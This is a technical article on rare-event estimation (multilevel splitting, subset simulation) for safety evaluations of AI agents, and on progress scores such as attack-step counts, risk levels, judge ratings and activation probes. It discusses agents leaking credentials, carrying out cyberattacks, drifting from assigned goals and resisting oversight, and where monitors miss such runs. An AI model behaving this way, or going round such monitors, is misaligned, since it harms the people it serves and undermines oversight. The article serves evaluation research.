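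Repeating the experiment twenty times does not help much, because there is about an 83% chance that all twenty repetitions miss the hidden route. Their results would then agree well with one another. Each estimates the visible route's probability with a relative error of about 23%, so the usual 95% confidence interval for their average would run from about 0.9 to 1.1 in a million, while the true total is 10 in a million. If exactly one of the twenty finds the hidden route, the average jumps to about 50 in a million, five times too high.

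Bréhier and Lelièvre judge a score by comparing the observed variance with the variance the committor would give. An evaluator who made this comparison after twenty misses would conclude that her score was good, because it ranks the visible runs well.

For the hidden route, the experiment is no better than direct sampling. One repetition has a relative error of about 950%, compared with 1,000% for 1,000 ordinary runs, but its later stages take up to 5,000 more runs. To measure $p$ to within 10%, the evaluator would need about 9 million starting runs. The 20,000 starting runs from the twenty repetitions still serve as a direct test. If none of them leaks by the hidden route, the $3/n$ bound limits the probability of a leak by that route to about 1 in 6,700.

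Glasserman and colleagues took the name "apparent bias" from earlier work on importance sampling and proved a general version of the result for splitting. As the event becomes rarer, the estimate approaches the probability of the routes the experimenter finds, unless the number of runs grows fast enough for the neglected route to appear. In the example, that probability is one tenth of $p$.

They also demonstrated the problem on two queues in a row, where customers leaving the first queue join the second. The rare event was that both queues were long at the same time, and the thresholds required the two to grow together. With one choice of service speeds, this usually happened when the first queue grew far beyond its target and then emptied into the second. Runs on this route had a short second queue for a long time, so they made little progress as measured by the thresholds. After 16 hours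 and about 12 billion simulated steps, the estimate for one of the rarest cases was five orders of magnitude too low.

With other service speeds, the queues usually did grow together, and the estimates were much better. For the rarest case, though, the 99% confidence interval was still far from the true value. Glasserman and colleagues conclude that splitting is less simple than it looks, because it depends critically on understanding how the rare event happens.

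*On efficiency of multilevel splitting*, a later paper, presents a more encouraging result, a splitting scheme that stays efficient as the event becomes rarer. The scheme is designed entirely from a large-deviations analysis, which identifies the most likely way for a rare event to occur. That analysis requires a mathematical model of the process, which nobody has for a language-model agent in a realistic environment.

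### Breitung's counterexamples to subset simulation

Subset simulation can also follow the wrong route. Karl Breitung's *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) collects examples, which a journal published in 2019 with the added subtitle *Counterexamples*. He argued that most papers on the method tested it on easy cases, and that researchers should also look for cases where it fails.

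One of his examples has two independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution. The system fails if the first input exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. About 99% of failures come from the first input. The score measures the remaining distance to failure, with zero meaning that the system has failed:

- As the first input rises from 0 to 3.5, its distance falls slowly from 0.85 to 0.5, and then drops quickly to zero at 4.
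- As the second input rises from 0 to 2, its distance falls quickly from 2.3 to 0.3, and then declines slowly to zero at 5.

The score is the smaller of the two distances. It falls to 0.3 when either the first input reaches 3.7 or the second reaches 2, and the second event is about 200 times more likely. Samples from the second route therefore crowd out those from the first, although the first accounts for nearly all the failures. If a run finds only the second route, its estimate is around 3 in 10 million, while the true probability is about 3 in 100,000.

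In another example, Breitung changed the score but not the failure region. He reports that this reduced the estimate from 3.17 in 100,000 to 2.87 in 10 million. The formula printed in the 2017 version doesn't seem to support this result, because it makes the score improve first in the direction of the more probable failure. The example with two distances is better evidence, since other researchers have repeated it.

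Breitung also tested a case with four failure regions of equal probability. In fifty runs, subset simulation found all four regions nine times, three regions 29 times, two regions 11 times and one region once. He warned that missing regions could lead to systematic underestimates, but losing a region should not lower the estimate in this case because, by symmetry, samples in every region have the same chance of passing each threshold. Missing a region would still matter to an evaluator who wants to know all the ways an agent can cause damage.

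More samples would solve every one of his examples, but his most serious objection is that users cannot tell from the output when they need more. He therefore advises engineers to use subset simulation only if they can check the result with another method, such as a direct mathematical search for the most probable failure points.

*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) reports 10,000 repeats of the example with two distances at each of several sample sizes. With 500 samples per stage, the average estimate was 3.23 in 100,000, very close to the reference value of 3.19 from 100 million direct samples. But the relative error was 290%, and a typical estimate was off by a factor of about 80. The method therefore only appears biased in this example, and averaging enough runs gives the right answer. With 4,000 samples per stage, the relative error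 fell to 92%, but a typical estimate was still off by a factor of five.

One proposed repair divides the input space into bins by direction and gives each bin its own thresholds, so that samples in one direction cannot displace those in another. With 500 samples per stage and a dividing line between the two routes, the relative error fell to 133% and the typical error to a factor of about three, for nearly the same number of evaluations. When the line cut through the second route, one bin contained parts of both routes, and the relative error was 296%, no better than before. The repair therefore works only if the evaluator has some idea of where the routes lie.

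Other researchers also accept that the problem exists. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, say that the shape of the input space or the score can keep the random walks from exploring properly, and offer another modification of the algorithm. *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, by Yang, Cao and colleagues including Siu-Kui Au, who helped invent the method, calls subset simulation robust and efficient but also proposes an improvement for systems whose parts engineers can describe with different formulas.

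### Learning the committor from earlier runs

If nobody can write down a good score, an evaluator can try to learn one from finished runs. She labels each state 1 if the dangerous event followed and 0 if it did not, then trains a model to predict the label from the state and the number of steps left. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best prediction is the committor.

The difficulty is the lack of positive examples. If 1 in 100,000 runs produces a leak, 10,000 ordinary runs contain 0.1 leaks on average, and a model that always predicts "no leak" is almost always right. Fan and colleagues note that ordinary simulations provide almost no information about the committor when the event is rare.

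A pilot splitting experiment with a rough score can provide better data, because it breaks the prediction into easier steps. At the last threshold, a snapshot's committor is roughly the fraction of its copies that went on to leak. At the threshold before it, each copy that reached the last threshold gets the estimated committor of the state in which it crossed, and each copy that ended without crossing gets zero. The average of these values estimates their snapshot's committor. Repeating this step back to the first threshold gives a rough value for every snapshot, and a model can learn to predict these values for new states.

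The evaluator should then keep the learned score fixed and use it in a new experiment, as with thresholds from a pilot experiment. Fan and colleagues' proof that their estimator is unbiased requires that the learned function does not depend on the runs that produce the estimate.

Fan and colleagues get training data by working backwards from the rare outcome. They start a simulated molecule in its rare shape, let it relax to a common one, and read the path in reverse. This is valid because their simulated molecules are reversible, meaning that in equilibrium a path and its reverse are equally probable. Agents aren't reversible in this way, so we would learn little about how they come to leak by starting a run from a leak and reading it in reverse.

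A learned score isn't always better than a simple one. Fan and colleagues tested adaptive splitting on a small peptide with two scores, one built from the molecule's angles and one taken from a trained classifier. Over eight broad sets of starting shapes, estimates from both scores were typically off by a factor of about 2.2, but the classifier score needed nearly three times as much computation. Over four narrower sets, the classifier score was typically off by a factor of 1.8, compared with 2.1 for the angle score.

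The greater danger is that the model learns only about routes that earlier runs have found. In the log upload example, 99.1% of pilot experiments contain leaks only by the visible route. Their data contain no evidence that preparing a folder of logs is dangerous, so a model trained on them will probably give runs that do this a committor near zero. If the rough score happened to keep a few of these runs, the learned score may remove them. Further training on the same kind of data would rank runs on the visible route more accurately and bring the estimates closer together, at around 1 in a million.

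Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2023), in *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting*, address a similar problem in physical models whose true score takes a great deal of computation. They replace it with an approximation that is faster to compute, and improve the approximation by computing the true score at selected points. For rare events, those points must lie close to the real failure region, because that is where the approximation needs to be accurate. But if the algorithm moves towards the highest approximate scores too early, the samples may gather in a region that scores highly only because the approximation is wrong there. The algorithm therefore stops raising the threshold when the approximation becomes too unreliable, computes the true score for one of the samples at that level, and continues with the improved approximation.

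Their method needs a guaranteed limit on the approximation error at every point, which a model that predicts an agent's behaviour normally lacks. An evaluator could still follow the same principle by raising the thresholds only as far as her training data reach, then collecting new runs there before going further. She could also set up separate bins for agents that work in different ways, such as uploading files, sending email or changing access rights, and continue some runs in each bin even if their learned scores are low. This would keep the log upload in the experiment if she had given uploads their own bin, but a route nobody had thought of could still be lost.

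## Progress scores that can be measured on agents

An evaluator who cannot calculate the committor needs a score that she can compute on an unfinished run and that usually rises as the run gets closer to the dangerous event. Researchers already compute several such scores, mostly to compare models or to stop an agent before it does harm. They did not design these scores for splitting, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well each score would rank runs by danger.

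### Completed steps of a known attack

An evaluator who knows which steps lead to the dangerous event can count how many the agent has completed. The five stages of the credentials example can be counted this way. Another example is The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute built to test how well models carry out cyberattacks. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, and the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The steps include exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine.

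The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the whole attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18.

A step count has advantages as a progress score. A program can check the steps, the count never falls, and 32 steps allow up to 32 thresholds. The count also predicts the final event to some extent, because the later steps build on the earlier ones.

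However, the steps are not equally hard. A run that has been stuck at step 18 for hours gets a higher score than one that has just reached step 12 and is advancing quickly. The remaining budget matters too. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that models kept making progress up to the limit, so a run at step 18 is much more likely to finish with 80 million tokens left than with one million. An evaluator could instead score each run by its estimated chance of finishing, given its current step and remaining budget.

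A bigger problem is that the institute told the model to attack. The count therefore measures how far an agent can get, but not whether an agent with an ordinary task would start an attack. Suppose one ordinary run in 10,000 starts an attack, and three in ten of those attacks succeed. The probability of a successful attack is then 3 in 100,000, and nearly all of that rarity comes from how seldom runs reach step 1. Every run scores zero before that step. With 5,000 starting runs, there is a 61% chance that none of them begins an attack, in which case no run reaches any of the 32 thresholds. For unprompted attacks, the evaluator needs another score for the behaviour that leads up to the first step.

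The count also misses any attack that isn't on the list, such as tricking an employee into sending the data. The fractions measured on this network may not hold on others, because this one has no active defenders and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms.

### Accumulated access and irreversible actions

Many harmful runs follow no sequence of steps that an evaluator could write down in advance, but they still require certain conditions. An agent can leak credentials only if it has read them and has a way to send them out. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks three such conditions: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules assign each of the 60 possible combinations to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, a run is elevated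 if the agent has read credentials, and critical if it has also executed code. It is violated once the agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible.

They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and recorded 357 traces of about eight steps each. They used 285 of the traces to count how often a run moved from one level to another in a single step. The table shows the resulting transition model, pooled across all tasks. They report the five-step figures for mild and critical, and the other two are calculated from the rounded one-step probabilities.

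| Present level | Next: safe | Next: mild | Next: elevated | Next: critical | Next: violated | Violated within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – | about 27% |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% | 46.3% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% | about 30% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% | 29.5% |

Mild runs are thus more likely than critical ones to end in a violation within five steps, even though higher levels are supposed to mean higher risk. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this mainly to the mix of tasks. Many of the mild states come from research and communication tasks, such as writing to clients, and every trace from those tasks ended in a violation. The critical states come from all kinds of tasks, including system administration, where violations were rare.

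An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 85% of mild states and 97% of critical states lead to a violation within five steps in communication tasks, compared with 2% and 4% in technical tasks. Critical states are worse in both kinds of task, but if communication tasks supply half of the mild states and only a quarter of the critical ones, the pooled rate is higher for mild states (43.5%) than for critical ones (27%). Dhodapkar and Pishori report that the levels have the expected order once they fit a separate model to each kind of task.

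If an evaluator runs splitting on a mixture of tasks and uses the pooled levels as her score, she would mistakenly copy a system administrator's agent that has read a password file for good reasons, and drop an agent that is about to email customer data to a client. She could instead use the probability of a violation given the type of task, the level and the number of steps left, which is a rough committor.

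Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent left unsupervised will eventually commit a violation. They attribute this to the rule that data access and tool use can only go up, but under that rule alone a run could stay at critical forever. The conclusion also requires that every level in the pooled model has some fixed chance of leading to a violation, directly or through higher levels, and that no state represents a finished task. A critical run therefore continues until it commits a violation, with a 7% chance of doing so at each step. Its chance of avoiding a violation for $n$ steps is $0.93^n$, which is about 3% after 50 steps and less than 0.1% after 100.

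Real agents finish their tasks and stop, and 171 of the 357 traces ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the claim applies only to agents that work indefinitely, and that the probability of a violation within the expected length of a task matters more in practice. Pooling also exaggerates the long-run risk, because the 7% is an average over tasks where critical runs often end in a violation and tasks where they hardly ever do. A run that has stayed at critical for 50 steps probably belongs to a safe task, but the model still gives it a 7% risk at the next step.

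To show that the levels predict danger, they tested a monitor with a separate model for each type of task. On 72 new traces, it flagged 94.7% of the runs with violations, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and 11.8% of the safe runs. But the type of task may account for nearly all of this. Violations occurred in 180 of the 200 communication and data-handling traces and in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run from the start would catch 97% of all violations and wrongly flag 12% of safe runs. That rule would be useless for splitting on a single task, because it would give every run the same score.

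Within a single type of task, the levels separate runs less clearly. In communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85.1% from the mild level and 96.9% from the elevated level. In data-handling tasks, it was between 56% and 67% from every level. The levels might work better for a rarer event, because the chances could differ more between levels, but nobody seems to have tried this.

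Five levels allow at most four thresholds, though an evaluator could get more by ranking all 60 combinations. The rules also miss some harms. An agent that deletes a production database without using the network can't reach the violated level. The classifier also treats an email with a properly anonymised summary as a leak, because its classification is based on tools and not content.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe a continuous alternative, a running total of risk. For each action the agent takes without a check, the system adds the estimated probability that the action is wrong, multiplied by how bad the consequences would be:

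$$H_t = \sum_{i<t} \hat p_i\,\hat c_i$$

One progress score multiplies each action's chance of error by its consequence, then adds up the results over the run. An action with a 20% chance of error and a consequence of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 adds 0.1. The total measures the risk the agent has already taken, so a long routine run can score higher than a short one that is about to go wrong. In a computer simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave each run a fixed risk budget and required checks once the agent had used it up. This raised the share of runs with a harmful side effect from 7.0% to 11.8% with the same amount of computing, because many of the checks were on low-risk actions late in the run.

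### Learned probabilities of reaching an unsafe state

ProbGuard, formerly called Pro2Guard, more directly estimates the quantity that splitting needs (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026, *PROBGUARD*). An expert first defines a few yes-or-no questions about the state of the task. For a household robot that cooks, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is one abstract state. The system then estimates the transition probabilities $\hat P$ by counting how often recorded runs moved from one state to another.

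From these, ProbGuard calculates the probability that a run will stay safe. One minus that probability is an estimated committor $\hat u$, which is 1 in the unsafe state and elsewhere satisfies

$$\hat u(s) = \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\,\hat u(s')$$

The risk in a state is the average of the risks in the states that may follow it, weighted by how likely each one is. If 80% of moves lead to a state with a 5% risk and 20% lead to one with a 50% risk, the current risk is 14%. The basic version estimates the probability that the run will ever become unsafe. For splitting, an evaluator would want the probability that it becomes unsafe within a limited number of steps, a version Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also describe.

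ProbGuard was tested on a simulated household agent that uses GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without a monitor, 40.63% of the agent's runs became unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. When ProbGuard stopped every run whose estimated chance of staying safe fell below 50%, these shares fell to 21.35% and 41.14%. The monitor therefore prevented about 47% of the unsafe outcomes but lost about 31% of the completed tasks. Raising the threshold to 90% prevented 94% of the unsafe outcomes but lost 82% of the completed tasks. The score rates unsafe runs as riskier than safe ones more often than chance would, but not by a wide margin.

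A second test used a self-driving system with no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. With the limit at 30%, it raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives, but at 50% it raised false alarms on three quarters of them.

The method estimates the probability of rare events poorly. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs, which will almost never include an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. To avoid treating unseen moves as impossible, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation of every permitted move. If runs have left a state 184 times and four moves are permitted, an unseen move gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, the estimate is about 500 times too high.

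This error wouldn't affect splitting if it changed every state's score by the same factor, since splitting uses only the order of the scores. But the error depends on how often runs have visited the state. With only six visits, the same unseen move would get a probability of 10%. The score would therefore steer copies towards unfamiliar states, whether or not they are dangerous. This may help the evaluator find new routes, but it wastes copies if most unfamiliar states are harmless.

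The method's statistical guarantee doesn't help with rare events either. It limits the error in the estimated probability to 0.1 with 95% confidence, and even that would require between 185 and 1,016 runs in the less demanding version. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, a model that predicted zero risk in every state would meet this standard. An evaluator would get more useful data from snapshots from a pilot splitting experiment.

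Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name the choice of abstract states as a main weakness. If no question covers whether the agent has found an administrator's password, runs with and without the password share a state and a score. The guarantee does not cover such errors.

### Judge ratings of partial transcripts

A judge model can read the whole transcript, so it doesn't need an expert to know in advance which facts matter. In Anthropic's auditing tool *Petri* (2025), an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools for the model under test, and a judge model then rates the transcript for behaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A related tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), takes one behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often and how severely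 it occurs.

Model judges agree fairly well with people on finished transcripts. Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess* cites Anthropic's figures for 40 hand-labelled transcripts. The rank correlation with the human labels (1 would mean an identical ranking) was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Different judges agree less with one another. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compares three judge models on several hundred Petri transcripts. The rank correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.60 to 0.92, with the lowest for compliance with harmful requests. Agreement would probably be worse in a splitting experiment, because the runs that remain after a few thresholds all look suspicious and the judge has to rank them by smaller differences.

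In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the "concerning" rating from Petri's judge almost perfectly separated normal models from versions whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. Splitting requires ratings that distinguish between runs of the same agent on the same task, which is harder.

Petri rates each transcript at the end of the conversation, but for splitting, the judge would have to rate unfinished runs and predict what comes next. The question would have to change from "How concerning is this behaviour?", which measures only the severity so far, to something like "How likely is the agent to send the credentials out within the next 60 steps?"

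The closest published test comes from Dhodapkar and Pishori, who used a judge as a baseline for their monitor. After each step, Claude Haiku decided whether the latest action was a violation. It flagged 52.6% of the runs with violations and 38.2% of the safe ones. When it also saw the three most recent actions, the figures rose to 57.9% and 47.1%, so the extra context mostly led it to flag more runs of both kinds. The test put the judge at a disadvantage, because it wasn't asked to predict later violations and the labels came from rules that ignore what an email contains. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that a judge can identify the runs that will go wrong.

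Ratings may also stay flat for much of a run. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri on GPT-4.1 and four fine-tuned versions of it. Their average "concerning" ratings all fell between 2.82 and 3.04 on a 1-to-10 scale, although multiple-choice tests had found differences between the models. One untested explanation in the paper is that short conversations rarely build up enough pressure to bring out bad behaviour. If that is right, early ratings will do little to distinguish the runs that later become dangerous from the rest.

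A scale from 1 to 10 allows at most nine thresholds, and many runs will tie. The evaluator can get a finer score by averaging several ratings of the same transcript or by asking the judge for a probability. Because the judge may give a different answer each time, the evaluator should have each step rated once, save the rating with the snapshot and let all copies inherit it. The estimate then remains unbiased, because the rating is part of the run's history. Rating old steps again and moving the copying points after seeing how a run ended would bias the estimate.

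Rating every step takes a lot of compute because the judge has to reread a growing transcript. In a run of 200 steps, it would read about 100 times the length of the full transcript. Rating every tenth step reduces this to about ten times, but the evaluator may notice a level crossing up to nine steps late.

Some judges also refuse to rate transcripts about the dangerous subjects that matter most. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. The judges in that test were rating the auditor's behaviour, but they could also refuse to rate an agent's. If the software recorded a refusal as a score of zero, splitting would discard some of the most dangerous runs. The evaluator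 should send refused transcripts to another judge or give them a high score.

A judge also can't use facts that aren't in the transcript. In the log upload example from the previous section, the judge would have only a record of an agent preparing a folder of logs, unless the evaluator also gave it a description of the folder's contents.

### Persona directions and probes

An evaluator with access to the model's activations can also compute a score from them. A *persona vector* is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character or trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed such vectors for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play each role, then averaged its activations over the replies.

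The Assistant Axis is the average activation when the model behaves as its usual helpful self, minus the average over all the roles. To get a score, the evaluator projects the activations from the latest turn, $\bar h$, onto this direction $v$ and reverses the sign:

$$\phi = -\langle \bar h, v\rangle$$

The score rises as the model moves away from its normal persona. It is continuous, so ties are practically impossible, and calculating it takes almost no extra computation.

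Lu and colleagues tested whether this score predicts harmful replies one turn later. They created 2,750 opening turns in which the model played a role and answered a harmless question. They then followed each with 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, and measured how often the model complied. In the terms used here, each opening turn is a state, and the compliance rate estimates its one-turn committor. The correlation between the score and this rate was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the score explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between states. Models close to their normal persona very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther from it, compliance depended on the role, and a model playing a demon complied more often than one playing an angel at a similar distance.

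This is better evidence than most other scores have, but it may not apply to agents. Lu and colleagues also followed conversations of up to 15 turns and found that models moved far from the Assistant persona when they discussed their own nature or users' emotional problems, but hardly moved in coding conversations. Since many agents write code, their scores might differ by little more than noise.

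The score also depends mostly on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position changed from the previous reply. For an agent, the latest tool output would probably have a similar effect. A strange web page might push a run over a threshold, but the agent could be back to normal by the next step, so copying the run when it crossed the threshold would gain the evaluator very little.

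Lu and colleagues also showed that the direction influences behaviour. When they kept the activations from moving too far from the Assistant persona, harmful replies to role-play attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. But about 40% of the harmful replies remained even though the activations stayed within their usual range, and the score would miss those. It would also miss accidents, since an agent can upload the wrong folder while behaving like a helpful assistant.

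A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a specific property from a model's activations. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model was about to call a tool. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.4 across many layers of nearly every model in the study. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that probes can detect a model's choice of action before the model starts to write its reasoning.

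Such a probe could help with destructive commands that have no earlier sign in the transcript, because the choice may be visible in the activations before the command appears. But the probes in these two papers predict only the next action, and splitting also requires a score that shows many steps earlier which runs are getting closer to the dangerous behaviour. They also predict ordinary tool calls, which have plenty of examples to train on. A probe for leaks would probably have to be trained on staged leaks, and it might then respond to features found only in the staged examples.

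### Goal drift

In some runs, an agent gradually stops following its instructions. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this with a simulated investment fund. The agent receives a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and then reads emails and news articles that favour a different goal, such as profit. The simulation identifies which goal each purchase serves.

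Their main score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without it. Let $\phi_e$ be the share of the available budget that the agent spends in line with its goal under pressure, and $\phi_b$ the share in the baseline run. The score is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

The first score measures how much the share of its budget that an agent spends in line with its goal drops under pressure. If the share is 80% in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A second score measures inaction, such as keeping polluting companies that the agent should sell after a temporary period of chasing profits. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the evaluator can recalculate the first after every step.

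Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 random seeds per setting. When the instructions only named profit as the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Firmer instructions reduced them sharply. In the tests with a temporary goal, most models drifted more the longer they had pursued that goal, and more through inaction than through action.

These results suggest that an agent's history affects its later drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had a positive action score in 240 runs with a temporary goal, but when it continued from a history written by GPT-4o mini, the model that drifted most, its score was sometimes positive. Most of the differences in that experiment were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues did not test whether runs that drift more at an early step also drift more, or do more harm, later.

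The 240 clean runs also show a practical problem. If nearly every run scores exactly zero, reaching the first threshold is itself a rare event, as with the attack steps. And because the score averages over the whole run, it reacts slowly to sudden changes. If each quarter has the same budget, an agent that follows its goal for 29 quarters and then puts the entire budget for the 30th into the wrong companies scores only about 0.03.

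An evaluator could adapt the idea to other tasks if a program can sort actions into those that serve the assigned goal and those that don't. For a coding agent, the score might be the share of edits made outside the folders it is allowed to change. Such a score would miss damage an agent causes while doing exactly what it was told, and it would give a harmless distraction a higher value than a small step towards a leak.

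### Comparing the scores

Before relying on any of these scores, an evaluator can test it much as Lu and colleagues tested theirs. She could take 30 snapshots with nearly the same score and continue each one 50 times towards the next threshold. If every snapshot has the same 0.1 probability of reaching the threshold, the measured rates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. A much wider spread means that the score gives similar values to runs that are not equally dangerous, and that the copies will carry less information than the error formula assumes. The test covers only the kinds of states that her runs have already reached.

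| Score | Scale | Evidence that it predicts later danger | What it can miss | Rarity of the outcomes in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed attack steps | 0 to 32 | later steps build on earlier ones | the decision to attack, unlisted attacks | 3 in 10 attempts succeeded |
| Access and irreversibility | 5 levels, 60 combinations | higher levels are riskier within a type of task, often only slightly | damage without network use, the content of messages | violations in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the task |
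| Learned reachability | 0 to 1, one value per abstract state | stopping runs below 50% prevented 47% of unsafe outcomes and lost 31% of completed tasks | anything the expert's questions leave out | 41% of household runs unsafe |
| Judge ratings | usually 1 to 10 | agreement with people on finished transcripts, weak results on unfinished ones | facts outside the transcript, runs the judge won't rate | violations in about half of the unfinished runs |
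| Assistant Axis | continuous | correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with harmful replies one turn later | accidents, harm in the normal persona | rates below 1 in 440 not measurable |
| Probes | continuous | prediction of the next tool call | danger several steps away | ordinary tool calls |
| Goal drift | 0 to 1 | more drift after a longer temporary goal | sudden acts, harm that serves the assigned goal | no action drift in 240 runs of one model |

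None of these tests involved a dangerous event rarer than 1 in 1,000. Even the 240 runs without action drift rule out only rates above about 1 in 80. The scores tested on rarer events are simpler and apply to a single reply or token. Eshra and colleagues used the length of a reply for an event with a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and Parulekar and Liu used the margin between two token scores for probabilities down to 1 in a billion. Both scores measure the distance to the event, which is much harder for an agent with a hundred steps left.

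## Errors that bias the estimate

A poor progress score makes the estimates scatter, and apparent bias can persist through many repetitions, but the average still approaches the true probability if the experiment is repeated enough times. Other errors shift the value that the average approaches, so repeating the experiment ten thousand times gives a very precise but wrong estimate.

### Danger that crosses no threshold

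In the log upload example, runs on the hidden route crossed all the thresholds at once, because the top threshold was the leak itself. Suppose the evaluator instead uses a judge's rating as the score, with a target of 90. The judge rates the upload 15, because nothing in the transcript shows what the folder contains. The run has leaked the credentials, but the algorithm removes it like any other low-scoring run. The estimate therefore misses the hidden route, which accounts for nine tenths of the true probability of 1 in 100,000, and the average converges to 1 in a million, the probability of the visible route alone.

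The repair is to give the highest score to any run in which the dangerous event has occurred:

$$\phi^*(X_t) = \begin{cases} \ell_{\max} & \text{if the event has occurred by step } t \\ \phi(X_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is any value above the target. The average is then 1 in 100,000 again, although nearly all experiments still miss the hidden route. The repair has turned a bias into variance, which the evaluator can reduce with more runs.

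The evaluator can also count the leaks among the removed runs. The general estimator of Bréhier and colleagues includes every run the algorithm made, and each removed run keeps the weight it had at removal. With $N$ = 1,000, a leak in a run from the first round of removals adds 1/1,000 to the estimate. A leak in a run removed when the running product has fallen to 0.01 adds 1/100,000. This version is unbiased even if some dangerous runs have low scores, and she can apply it to saved logs after the experiment.

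Both repairs require checking every run for the leak, including the uneventful ones. A program can do this with almost no compute by searching the network log for the credentials, but a judge would have to read thousands of routine transcripts.

### Tied scores

In the credentials example, about 900 of 1,000 runs tie at zero when the score is the furthest stage reached. Removing all 900 together gives the correct factor, $1 - 900/1{,}000 = 0.1$. An evaluator using $k=1$ might instead remove the tied runs one at a time and multiply the estimate by 0.999 after each removal.

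The result depends on where the replacements start. If they start only from states that score above zero, clearing the ties takes 900 rounds and gives a factor of $0.999^{900}$, or about 0.41, which is four times too high. If they can start from a state that scores exactly zero, nine in ten of them tie again, so clearing the ties takes about 9,000 rounds and gives a factor of $0.999^{9{,}000}$, or about 0.00012, which is 800 times too low.

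*Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) shows that using more runs doesn't remove this error, and derives corrected formulas. If $r$ removed runs had the same score, the factor for that score should be $1 - r/N$ when replacements must score higher, and $(N-1)/(N-1+r)$ when they may tie. In the example, the second formula gives 999/9,999, again about 0.1. Walter also suggests breaking ties with a random number between 0 and 1, after which the ordinary formula holds. This corrects the count but doesn't make the score more informative, because the random number is unrelated to danger.

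Bréhier and colleagues measured the damage on their simulated particle, with six million repetitions per setting and $k=1$.

| Treatment of ties | Runs ($N$) | Average estimate, easier case (× 10⁻⁴) | Average estimate, harder case (× 10⁻¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all tied runs, start copies above the threshold (correct) | 100 | 3.60 | 1.2 |
| Remove one run, start copies above the threshold | 100 | 1.74 | 0.014 |
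| Remove one run, let copies start at the threshold | 100 | 3.26 | 0.61 |
| Remove one run, let copies start at the threshold | 10 | 2.96 | 0.5 |

They attribute the low averages to extra rounds, each of which lowers the product. This explains the results when copies may start at the threshold. But when copies must start above it, extra rounds alone would make the estimate too high, as in the credentials example. The factor of 86 in the harder case therefore probably has another cause too.

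This mistake is easy to make. The algorithm printed in Gozzo's paper also seems to remove a fixed number of tied runs and let copies start where the score first equals the threshold. Bréhier and colleagues found that the bias disappears as the time steps shrink, so its effect on the option prices may be tiny, but an evaluator cannot shrink an agent's steps in the same way.

If all $N$ runs tie, the estimate is zero, and the evaluator must include this zero in her average. In the fixed-effort design with 20 runs per stage, about 48% of experiments end in zero, so averaging only the others would inflate the result by a factor of about 1.9.

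### Thresholds and random walks in subset simulation

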